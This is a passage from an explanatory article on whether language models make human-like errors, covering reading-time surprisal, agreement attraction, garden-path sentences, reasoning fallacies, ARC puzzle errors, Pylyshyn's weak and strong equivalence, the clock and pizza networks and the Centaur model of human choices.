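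The opposite error appeared on words such as "would" and "could". Large and small models give these words similar surprisal, but a large model's surprisals are lower overall, so the regression compensates with more milliseconds per bit. This makes the predicted reading times for "would" too long, while those for names remain too short.

The other half of the explanation is that language models have a more exact memory of the current passage than people do. Most large language models use a network design called the transformer, which keeps every earlier word fully available within a very long window. When a passage repeats, these models come to predict the repeated words with probabilities near 1. Oh and Linzen report that people predict the repeated words less accurately and speed up less on the second reading than they would if they remembered the passage word for word.

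Nested clauses give further evidence. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", readers struggle to work out that the rat ate the malt, and they slow down at the main verb far more than model surprisal predicts. In one study that Oh and Linzen cite, the gap narrowed when researchers reduced the influence of common words, which readers are likely to forget. In other studies, models fit reading times better when they were made to favour recent words or shown only a few words at a time, but one 2025 study found that a human-like fading memory made the fit worse.

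Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their explanation observational and preliminary, because most of it comes from people reading ordinary texts, without controls on what the readers knew or had to remember. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) describes a simpler proposed explanation, in which reading times follow simple statistics about short runs of words, and large models fit those times badly because they have learned more complicated statistics. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) supports this idea and notes that word frequency alone seems to account for much of the effect of surprisal.

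Oh and Linzen propose an experiment that could help separate the two explanations. Researchers would time people reading factual sentences and then ask whether they already knew the facts. If memory for facts is what matters, people who know where Presley was born should read "Tupelo" faster than people who don't. If readers rely mainly on short runs of words, knowing the fact should make less difference.

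The reversal also applies only to a model's final probabilities. Predictions read from the middle layers fit some reading measures better, so a model whose final probabilities fit poorly may still have earlier layers that fit better.

### Agreement errors

People make mistakes with sentences such as "The key to the cabinets were rusty". The verb should be "was", because the subject is "key". But readers find this sentence more acceptable than "The key to the cabinet were rusty", and they read the verb faster, apparently because the plural "cabinets" is nearby. Linguists call this agreement attraction. Oh and Linzen report that transformers make far fewer such errors than people do, as one would expect of a system with a better memory for which noun was the subject.

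Models also resemble people more on some types of sentence than on others. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) tested eleven models on material from an earlier reading experiment. In sentences like "The slogan on the posters were designed", the plural "posters" lowered the surprisal of "were" by 2.4 bits on average, making the wrong verb about five times as probable. All eleven models showed this effect, as people do. Nine also showed a smaller effect in ungrammatical sentences with a plural subject, where the human readers had shown none.

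The models no longer matched people when the distracting noun was outside a relative clause, as in "the marines that the officer were praising". People show the same pattern with these sentences as with the slogans and posters, but the models differed from one another and none reproduced it. Earlier studies had tested only sentences of the slogan type, often with a single model, and had mostly concluded that transformers make the mistakes people make.

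### Garden paths

Garden-path sentences give opposite results depending on whether researchers look at a model's surprisal or its answers. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) describes the usual test of surprisal. Researchers use ordinary sentences to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, then use that rate to predict the delay in garden-path sentences. If surprisal fully explained reading difficulty, the same rate would work for both kinds of sentence. Oh and Linzen report that the models predict only a mild delay where people often have severe difficulty. One possible reason is that a model can keep several readings of a sentence open at once, as Hale's program did.

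A model may misinterpret a sentence even when its surprisal is only mildly raised. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 models on seven kinds of difficult sentence, each followed by a question. Four of the seven were garden paths. For example, after "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the question was "Did the man hunt the deer?" The correct answer is no, because "the deer" is the subject of "ran" and the sentence doesn't say what the man hunted.

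People answered only 13.3% of the questions about sentences of this type correctly, well below the 50% they would get by guessing. The sentences evidently misled them, but the conditions were also hard. Unlike the models, which had access to the whole sentence, people saw each word for 400 milliseconds and could not go back, and any answer that took more than five seconds counted as wrong.

| Accuracy on difficult sentences | People | GPT-5, low thinking effort |
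|---|---|---|
| Garden paths (four kinds) | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Other difficult structures (three kinds) | 32.4% | 93.7% |

GPT-5 had little trouble with nested clauses or confusable nouns, but garden paths misled it too. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that the other structures mostly strain working memory, which models have plenty of, while a garden path requires readers to discard an interpretation they have already formed. In an earlier study, *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025), they found that models' misreadings also appeared in their paraphrases and drawings of garden-path sentences.

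More thinking removed most of GPT-5's difficulty with garden-path sentences, raising its accuracy to about 88% at high effort. But many smaller models got worse on these sentences when they were allowed to think.

Amouyal and colleagues also compared the models with people in two other ways. Larger models ranked the seven structures by difficulty in an order closer to the human one, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for OpenAI's o4-mini. (A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.) But people also do worse on a difficult sentence than on a plainer version of it, and this difference disappears in the strongest models, which do well on both versions, and in the weakest, which do badly on both.

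### Predicted fallacies

Mistakes in reasoning matter more directly to someone who relies on a model's conclusions. Consider this problem about a card game:

- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.
- Does it follow that Mary has an ace?

In an experiment on this kind of problem, 60% of people said yes. But that doesn't follow, because John could have the queen and someone else the jack, and Sally could happen to have a king as well.

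The Erotetic Theory of Reasoning ("erotetic" means "to do with questions") explains the mistake by supposing that people treat information as questions and answers. They treat the first statement as a question about which of two situations they are in, and the second as the answer. Sally's king fits the situation with Mary's ace, so they drop the other one. They would avoid the mistake if they asked a further question that made them reconsider the situation they dropped.

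The theory is precise enough to run as a computer program, so researchers can generate new problems and predict the mistakes people will make on them. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) produced 383 problems for which the theory predicts that people will draw a false conclusion. They wrote the problems as stories, such as an alchemist's notes on substances that are "time-bending" or "spirit-affecting", so that ordinary knowledge would not help. They asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. Software checked whether each answer was logically correct and whether the theory predicted that people would give it.

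For each model, they calculated:

fallacy rate = wrong answers that the theory predicts / all wrong answers

Models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, had higher fallacy rates, with a rank correlation of 0.360 (p = 0.0265). Accuracy on the problems averaged 40.6% and did not improve with rating.

Human fallacies can make up a larger share of a model's errors even as their number falls. Suppose one model gets 200 problems wrong, 40 of them through predicted fallacies, while a better model gets 100 wrong, 30 of them through such fallacies. The share rises from 20% to 30%, but the number falls from 40 to 30. The better model's errors look more human mainly because it makes fewer errors of other kinds.

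Richardson and colleagues found no significant trend in the number of fallacies, even though accuracy stayed flat and fallacies made up a rising share of errors. Accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 91.7% across only 38 models, and that much variation could hide a modest rise or fall in the number. The project page from the researchers' Oxford laboratory, HAILab's *Humans In Humans Out*, gives an earlier title for the study, "Stronger Language Models Produce More Human-Like Errors". That title is easy to read as a claim about the number of errors, which the results do not support.

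Even the trend in the share is moderate. A rank correlation of 0.36 accounts for about 13% of the variation in the models' ranking by fallacy rate. Other measures of capability showed a trend in the same direction, including training compute, with a correlation of 0.489 for the 19 models that had an estimate. No people answered the 383 problems, so the comparison is with a theory of human reasoning. The newest models dated from early 2025, and those that could reason at length were limited to 2,400 tokens of reasoning.

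The study's other result is better evidence of a human-like pattern. The order of the premises affects people's conclusions, although it makes no logical difference. When the premise about Sally's king comes first, it can't yet be used to pick between the two possibilities, because they haven't been introduced. Reversing the premises turned 68% of GPT-4.5's fallacies into correct answers, and the effect was statistically significant for most of the models.

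### Beliefs and everyday knowledge

Psychologists have long known that people judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. Many people accept "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers", although the argument is invalid, since cats also need water and are not flowers. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews work from 2024 that found the same bias in language models, both in syllogisms like this one and in a classic test of if-then rules.

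Newer results show that the bias varies widely between language models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared accuracy on syllogisms where logic and common sense agree with accuracy where they conflict. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 35.2% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, but only from 100% to 98.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Size alone did not explain the difference, since the much larger Llama 3.3 70B still fell from 85.3% to 53.6%, while GPT-OSS-20B lost less than a point. The models with almost no bias were all close to perfect on these problems, so they differed from people by avoiding the mistake.

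Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found the same thing in everyday reasoning. They gave 142 people and 46 models short scenes to complete. In one, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. People chose "colder", the correct answer, 79% of the time. When the scene had stew instead of coffee, they chose it less than 1% of the time, presumably because stew is usually heated on a stove. In a separate test, a different group of people tended to repeat their wrong answers when asked the same questions later, so carelessness does not explain the errors.

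The accuracy of Gemma 4 12B, a small model, correlated closely with that of people across categories of question (r = 0.89). It fit the human data better than any other model, but it got only 61% of questions right, compared with 71% for people. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 got 90% and 87% right and matched people less well, because they avoided mistakes that people often made. Choosing the most human-like model would therefore have meant choosing one that was wrong far more often than DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-5.2.

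### The same kinds of error on different problems

Two systems can make the same kind of mistake on different problems. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. A common human mistake is to turn the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

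The researchers had a program for the correct rule of nearly every puzzle. For each wrong answer, they asked a language model to change a few lines of the correct program, and kept a change only if the new program produced exactly that wrong answer. This worked for 49% of the human errors they considered and for between 51% and 63% of the errors from two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B (run at three levels of effort).

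The recovered programs show that people and models go wrong in similar ways. Both tend to settle on rules that are too simple or that fit only some of the examples. The most common error in both was using the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape. It made up 45% of the human errors that the method could reproduce and between 43% and 64% of the models' errors.

LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors. The classifiers did reasonably well with the two weaker configurations of GPT-OSS-120B but could not reliably distinguish people from the two that beat human accuracy. This suggests that the errors of better models look more human, but the better configurations also made fewer errors, which makes any difference harder to detect.

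Yet people and models tended to fail on different puzzles. The rank correlation between human and model success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between the models. Three of the four model configurations were the same model at different levels of effort, so some of the agreement between models is expected. Even so, someone might well recognise one of these models' mistakes as the kind a person would make, but be unable to predict which puzzle would cause it.

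People and models can also differ in this way when their scores are equal. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) used a game with four buttons, one of which lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. A player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then has to name the biased one. People and the best models both succeeded in about 61% of games. The best possible strategy succeeds in 67.8%.

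People and models lost their games in different ways. Several models that reasoned at length drew conclusions from the evidence at least as well as people did, but every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to try. Extended reasoning reduced the models' losses from poor conclusions by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but reduced their losses from poor button choices by only 3.0 points. A total score would not have shown this difference, which matters a good deal for a model that has to decide what to look up before it answers.

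### Does post-training make errors more human?

Post-training uses people's ratings, so it might make a model's mistakes more human. Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen (2024) tested this in *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*. They compared three versions of GPT-3: the original, one trained to follow instructions, and one trained further on human feedback. The tasks covered subject–verb agreement, judgments of whether sentences sounded acceptable, and knowledge of everyday events. The version trained on human feedback gave the most human-like answers, including the most human-like errors. It was also more uncertain on questions where people disagreed with one another.

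But instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses example responses, does not generally make models fit human reading times better. In *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (2023), LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5 models tended to fit reading times less well after tuning, while Falcon models fit them somewhat better. Tuned models also fit worse than untuned models that were equally good at predicting text. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) found that tuning did not generally improve the fit to reading times.

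These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Contreras Kallens and colleagues looked at answers to questions, which are what human raters judge. Reading times depend on the probability of each word in a text someone else wrote, and the rating process doesn't reward a model for getting those probabilities right. Training a model to answer more like a person can therefore leave its word probabilities no closer to a reader's expectations, or move them further away. All three studies used models that are now several generations old, and companies have since changed post-training a great deal, so the size of either effect in current models is unknown.

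### Where the resemblance grows and where it shrinks

| What researchers compared | What happens in more capable models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal and reading times | The fit improves, then worsens | Oh and Linzen |
| Order of difficulty of seven sentence structures | Moves closer to the human order as models get larger | Amouyal and colleagues |
| Extra difficulty of a hard sentence over a plain one | Disappears in the strongest models | Amouyal and colleagues |
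| Share of wrong answers that are predicted fallacies | Rises moderately | Richardson and colleagues |
| Accuracy on everyday scenes | Matches people less well in the best models | Studdiford and Lupyan |
| Type of error on ARC puzzles | Becomes harder to tell from human error | LeGris and colleagues |

Much of the disagreement comes from how each measure treats what a model gets right. A model that rarely errs cannot share many of people's mistakes. Scores that compare performance across all items therefore tend to fall once a model is better than people, while scores based only on the remaining mistakes can keep rising. A developer choosing a model by its human-likeness could rank the same two models in opposite orders, depending on whether the score came from reading times or from the kinds of fallacy the models commit.

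## Does matching human behaviour show that a model works the way people do?

The results so far concern models' outputs, such as which words they assign low probability and which questions they get wrong. Inferring that a model that behaves like a person also works like one goes beyond these results. If the inference were sound, a psychologist who knew why people get the problem about Mary's ace wrong would also know why a model does, and could work out what else the model would get wrong.

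Different procedures can give the same output. David Marr's example is a cash register, which shows the same total whether it adds in decimal or in binary. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn makes the same point about computers, which routinely do sums in ways that people don't learn at school.

### Weak and strong equivalence

Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also produce those outputs by the same procedure. In Dawson's version, from the textbook chapter *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, strongly equivalent systems must also build that procedure from the same basic operations.

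Dawson illustrates weak equivalence with ELIZA, a program from 1966 that imitated a psychotherapist by looking for keywords. In an example from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, someone who typed "My father is afraid of everybody" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?", because the program ranked "father" above "everybody" and had stock replies for each. Some users were hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human, but anyone who set out to test it soon exposed it. Its keyword search produced much the same replies as a therapist's understanding only in short, friendly conversations.

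### Why errors and response times are better evidence

Correct answers are weak evidence of the method used, because any method that works gives the same answer. For example, every working method of multiplication gives 104 for 13 times 8. Response times and mistakes depend more on the method, so cognitive scientists give them more weight.

Dawson describes a 1960s experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg. People memorised a short list of items, saw one more item, and said as quickly as they could whether it was on the list. They might compare the new item with each remembered one and stop when they found a match, or they might always check the whole list. Both methods give the same answers but take different amounts of time. Suppose each comparison takes 40 milliseconds. People who stop at a match check about half the list on average when the item is there and all of it when it isn't,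 so each extra item on the list should add 20 milliseconds to a "yes" and 40 to a "no". For people who always check the whole list, each extra item should add 40 milliseconds to either answer. Sternberg found that longer lists slowed "yes" and "no" answers equally, which suggests that people keep checking after they have found the item.

Mistakes can reveal how a system stores information. Dawson cites 1964 work by Conrad, who found that people recalling a list of letters confused ones that sound alike, such as B and V. If they had stored the letters as pictures, they should have confused ones that look alike, such as E and F. Pylyshyn applies the same reasoning to a calculator. If it finds the logarithm of 1 unusually fast, it may have that answer stored. If the last digit of its answers is sometimes off by one, the cause is probably how it stores and rounds numbers.

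*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that even processing times cannot decide between rival computational models unless the states in those models correspond to brain states. A theorist can often rescue a model by changing the assumption about how long each step takes.

Response times are also hard to compare between people and language models. A standard transformer runs the same layers for every token, so a hard word takes about as much computation as an easy one. Researchers instead compare reading times with surprisal, a measure of how improbable a word is given the words before it. A good fit shows only that a model's probabilities predict a person's delays, not that both slow down at the same steps. Models that reason at length often write more on harder problems. The length of that reasoning is closer to a response time, but the text may leave out much of what the model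 computes.

### A machine that only looks things up

Block's 1981 paper describes an extreme case of weak equivalence. Block imagines programmers who list every conversation two parties could type in an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. The list is finite because English has a finite number of words. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers choose ones that Block's Aunt Bertha might give.

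Block imagines a machine that converses by searching a store of conversations. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After the interrogator replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence came from the programmers. He compares it to a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

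Block's machine only searches a list, but it can match people's errors as well as their successes. Block allows that the programmers could use a psychological theory to work out exactly what Aunt Bertha would say. The machine would then reproduce her arithmetic mistakes and fallacies, and a programmer could even add her hesitations. A psychologist who saw only the transcripts would find that its answers matched hers perfectly.

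Philosophers still dispute what this implies about intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that a machine's intelligence depends on its linguistic behaviour, not on the nature of its processes. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar defends the view that a system with the same inputs and outputs as a brain has the same mental properties, however it is wired. But this dispute is about what it takes to have a mind, and even if Pelczar is right, searching a list is a different procedure from whatever happens in Aunt Bertha's head.

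Block also thought that a system could be intelligent without working like a person. In the same paper, he imagined Martians who behave just as people do but have very different psychological mechanisms, and he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. A model could likewise be highly capable, and even trustworthy, without working like a person.

Nobody could build Block's lookup machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³ strings of ten words, and an hour's conversation is far longer than ten words. A language model with a trillion weights could store only a tiny fraction of such a list, so it must rely on more general procedures. Block's machine proves that a system can match human behaviour without working the way people do, but it doesn't show how likely that is for a real model.

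### How much should a match count?

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model shares the human process once it has matched human behaviour:

P(shared | match) = P(match | shared) × P(shared) / P(match)

Suppose that 20 out of 100 models share the human process for some task. A model that shares it gives the typical human response with probability 0.8, and a model that doesn't gives that response with probability 0.4. Then 16 of the 20 will match, and so will 32 of the other 80. Since 16 of the 48 matching models share the process, a match raises the probability that a model shares it from 0.20 to 0.33, but the model probably still works differently.

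The result depends heavily on how often models with a different process would match anyway:

| What the model matches | Matching models with the human process (of 20) | Matching models with a different process (of 80) | Probability of a shared process |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary response | 16 | 32 | 0.33 |
| An odd error that a different process rarely produces (probability 0.05) | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |
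| The same odd error, when the training text contains it (probability 0.76) | 16 | 61 | 0.21 |

An odd error that a model shares with people is strong evidence that it works as they do when a model that worked differently would be unlikely to make it. But if people often make the error in writing, a model can pick it up while learning to predict their text, whatever process it uses. The match then raises the probability that the model works as people do only from 0.20 to 0.21. Even if they were independent, ten such matches would raise it only to 0.29, while three ordinary matches would raise it to 0.67.

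Pylyshyn describes a box that shows how a pattern can come from the material a system handles. The box transmits English words in Morse code as electrical pulses. A double pulse ("i") usually comes before a single one ("e"), but the order reverses after a particular longer signal ("c"). An engineer who didn't know the pulses were English words might spend weeks looking for the circuit responsible. The pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c", and it would disappear if the box sent German or French.

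Language models are prone to this problem because people wrote most of the text they learn from. When someone types "the key to the cabinets were rusty", the error can end up in a later model's training data. The problem is worse for systems trained directly on human responses, such as Maia or Centaur, a language model trained on choices from psychology experiments. Richardson and colleagues used invented stories, such as the alchemist's notes, which make it harder for a model to repeat an answer it has seen, but the model could still have learned a habit of reasoning from human arguments.

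A model can't copy human reading times from ordinary text, because the text doesn't record them. But readers and models learn from the same language, so the words that readers find unexpected could also be the ones a model rates as unlikely, simply because those words are rare.

### Do hard tasks leave few solutions?

The starting probability of 0.2 was arbitrary, and some researchers would set it much higher. They appeal to the contravariance principle, which holds that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it. Many methods can tell a photograph of snow from one of coal, including crude ones such as measuring the average brightness, but far fewer can recognise a face from any angle and in any light. Two systems that succeed at a very hard task are therefore more likely to do it in similar ways.

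In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) defend a version of the view that, for language, matching human behaviour shows that a model works the way people do. They cite studies in which networks with different designs developed similar representations, and parallels between artificial networks and the human visual system. They also cite a recent finding that parts of the transformer's design resemble theories of working memory in sentence processing more closely than one might expect.

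Their article replies to commentaries on their earlier work. In one, Resnik describes aliens who come to Earth and learn to produce language by reading all the text ever written. Even if scientists could examine the aliens' brains, Resnik asks, "why in the world would one expect to find mechanistic correspondences" with people? Resnik doubts that the contravariance principle applies to language because, unlike object recognition, language breaks down into very distinct subproblems. In another commentary, Nair and Phillips accept that language models are useful for predicting how hard a sentence will be, but distinguish this from the psycholinguist's goal of describing the mental computation at each step.

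Futrell and Mahowald reply that psycholinguists have overemphasised the division into subproblems, and that people seem to handle sounds, grammar and meaning in a more unified way. They also think the aliens would be worth studying even if their brains worked differently. Resnik had pointed out that sharks find prey by sensing electric fields while dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from studying sharks. They would find out which parts of their own method are necessary for catching prey, and whether the two methods have anything in common at a more abstract level.

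This is a good argument for studying language models, but it gives little support for using human psychology to predict their behaviour. Loud noise can mask a dolphin's echoes but would not affect a shark's electric sense. A dolphin scientist who assumed that sharks hunt by echo would predict their success in quiet water but be wrong about when they fail. Futrell and Mahowald accept that convergence may not happen even where it is possible, and that researchers must check for it.

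The contravariance principle also depends on both systems facing the same task under the same limits. People have to understand speech as they hear it, and they soon forget the exact words, while a transformer keeps them all. A model could therefore have many workable ways to do a task that people can do in only a few.

Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, distinguish explanations of how something could happen from explanations of how it does. A model that learns a rule of grammar without any built-in knowledge of language shows that such knowledge isn't strictly necessary for learning the rule, even if children learn it another way. To explain how people actually learn it, a model would have to take in the same kind of input as people, broadly predict their behaviour, and have internal parts that correspond to human neural mechanisms at a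 suitable level of abstraction. They conclude that language models do not yet meet these conditions.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers can look for convergence directly in small networks that learn a simple task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to do modular addition, which in this case means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 59. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

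*The Clock and the Pizza* describes two algorithms that a neural network can use to add numbers as on a clock face. Both place the numbers around a circle. The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers to get the total. The pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between them, which lies inside the circle. For example, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all make 4 on a clock face, and the midpoints of all three pairs lie on the line that runs from 2 through the centre to 8. Each total has its own line, so the network can find the total by working out which line the midpoint is nearest to. The algorithm is named after the regions around these lines, which are shaped like slices of pizza.

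The pizza algorithm has trouble adding numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the totals differ. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Zhong and colleagues found that a pizza network was 32.8% accurate when restricted to one circle and 91.4% accurate with three.

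For a single circle, the algorithms give each possible answer c to the sum of a and b these scores, where w is a fixed angle:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both the clock and pizza formulas favour the correct answer, but the pizza score also depends on how far apart a and b are, and shrinks towards zero when they are nearly opposite. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a transformer whose attention, which sets how much each token draws on the others, was fixed. When they isolated individual circles in that network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. A network with ordinary, adjustable attention looked more like a clock. Both algorithms are meant to produce the same totals, so the evidence came from by-products of the computation, as in Sternberg's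 experiment.

This became a well-known example of networks learning different algorithms for the same task, but later work has challenged that interpretation. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza are two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each group of neurons arranges the numbers around a circle in its own order and narrows the answer to a set of neighbours on that circle, and only the correct answer fits all the sets well.

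In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined groups of neurons together in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation in a group's activity lay in a flat disc, the shape expected from a network that adds the two points as the pizza algorithm does. They conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. In one kind of network, which received the two numbers side by side without adding or mixing them first, the neurons formed a doughnut shape instead of a disc.

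These results give some support to convergence. However, the networks learned the same sums from the same kind of data by similar training, so they had much more in common than any language model has with a person. The dispute also shows how hard it is to establish strong equivalence. Researchers could inspect every weight in these tiny networks, and they still disagreed about whether two of them used the same algorithm. They disagreed partly about how much detail should count, because any two systems that add correctly use the same procedure if it is described coarsely enough, but hardly any do once the description is detailed enough. Anyone who claims that a model reasons as people do therefore has to specify the level of detail at which the two are supposed to agree.

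### Can comparing errors settle the matter?

*LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a system can predict a process well without working like that process. For example, a programmer can work out in their head what a short piece of code will print without translating it into machine instructions and running them one at a time, as a computer does. The post says models make human-looking errors mainly because they may be about as good at a task as inattentive people, or because the task has no clear right answer. In the comments, the author doubts that any experiment comparing only output errors, and not the mechanisms behind them, would be convincing.

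By contrast, one commenter thinks models do the same sort of thing as people making snap judgements. To test this, the commenter suggests that researchers generate a stream of data with a complex pattern, play it to a person as sound and feed it to an untrained transformer as tokens. After both had learned from the first part, the researchers would check whether the same moments in the rest surprised both the person and the transformer.

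Such a test would rule out imitation as an explanation, because the transformer would never have seen anything a person wrote. Other explanations would remain, since some parts of the stream might be hard for any learner to predict. The most informative matches would be errors that a good learner had no reason to make. Enough of those could make it quite probable that the transformer and people share a process, so the post is too pessimistic if it claims that output errors are not evidence. They could not rule out a different process that makes the same errors, but further tests might distinguish the two.

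In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) add that psychological tests rely on assumptions about the people who take them. They discuss a study in which GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories that test whether a child understands that someone else can hold a false belief. Another researcher then made small changes to the stories that should not have mattered to anyone who understood them, and performance fell sharply. GPT-3 is now an old model, but the difficulty of interpreting such tests remains. A child's success is good evidence of understanding partly because psychologists already know a good deal about how children's minds develop, and they can't assume that a network develops the same way.

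Millière and Buckner therefore want researchers to change parts of a network and see how its outputs change. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) recommends combining such interventions with close control over the model's training data. For agreement errors, researchers could train a model on text that contains no sentences like "the key to the cabinets were rusty". If the model still made the error, it could not have copied it from that text. They could then alter the activity that seems to carry the plural from "cabinets" to the verb and check whether the error disappeared. Interpretability researchers already do this for other behaviour when they trace circuits in language models.

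## What did the Centaur model of human choices establish?

Most of the comparisons so far cover a single kind of task. Centaur is a language model trained on the choices people made in 160 psychology experiments, which makes it the fullest test yet of what behavioural fit can show. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), who trained it, present it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* as a step towards a unified theory of the mind, but several groups of critics disagree.

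### Turning experiments into text

Binz and colleagues first assembled a dataset called Psych-101. They looked for experiments that had public records of every trial and could be put into words without losing much information, then wrote the text versions by hand. Each text gives the instructions, followed by a full record of one participant's session. The dataset holds 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. In many of the experiments, people learn by trial and error which of several slot machines pays best. Others test memory, planning or category learning.

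The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, to predict the choices. They used a method called QLoRA (quantized low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small correction to each layer. An ordinary layer multiplies its input X by a table of weights W. The corrected layer computes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

where α sets the strength of the correction, and training changes only L₁ and L₂. These two tables are very narrow. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it holds 64 million weights, while L₁ (8,000 by 8) and L₂ (8 by 8,000) together hold 128,000. Over the whole model, the additions come to 0.15% of Llama's size. Training took about five days on one graphics processor. It went through the data once and counted only errors in predicting what participants chose, ignoring the rest of the text.

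### How well does Centaur predict people?

The measure of fit is the negative log-likelihood, averaged over N choices:

NLL = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p(the choice the participant made)

This is the average surprisal of people's choices, calculated with natural logarithms instead of base 2. A lower score means the model predicted the choices better. A model that gives each of two options a probability of 50% scores 0.69.

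Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%, as well as on experiments that were not in Psych-101. One was a new version of the two-step task, a game in which a player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet, and on arrival picks an alien who may hand over treasure. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Another experiment, Maggie's farm, had three options, while the most similar game in Psych-101 had two. A third used logic questions based on a law school admission test, and Psych-101 contains no logical reasoning tasks.

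The table gives a percentage after each score. A model would get that score if it assigned that probability to every choice people actually made.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the training experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Magic carpets | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Maggie's farm | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
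| Logic questions | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | No comparison |

When tested on new participants, Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also fit human choices well in six experiments outside its training data, including studies of moral decisions and economic games. On logic, it assigned a probability of only 19% to the answer a person chose, though this was an improvement on Llama.

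The comparison with cognitive models gave Centaur an advantage. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that researchers usually fit such models to each participant separately. Binz and colleagues instead fitted each one with a single set of parameters for all participants, while Centaur could pick up a participant's habits from the earlier choices in the text. Llama could do this too, which may be why it came close to the cognitive models without any training on Psych-101.

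### Response times and brain activity

Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur could help predict response times, which it had not been trained on. Hick's law holds that people take longer to choose when the choice is more uncertain. The researchers therefore measured how evenly Centaur spread its probabilities over the options on each trial, and used this to predict nearly four million response times. Centaur's measure accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with 75% for Llama's and 77% for the cognitive models'.

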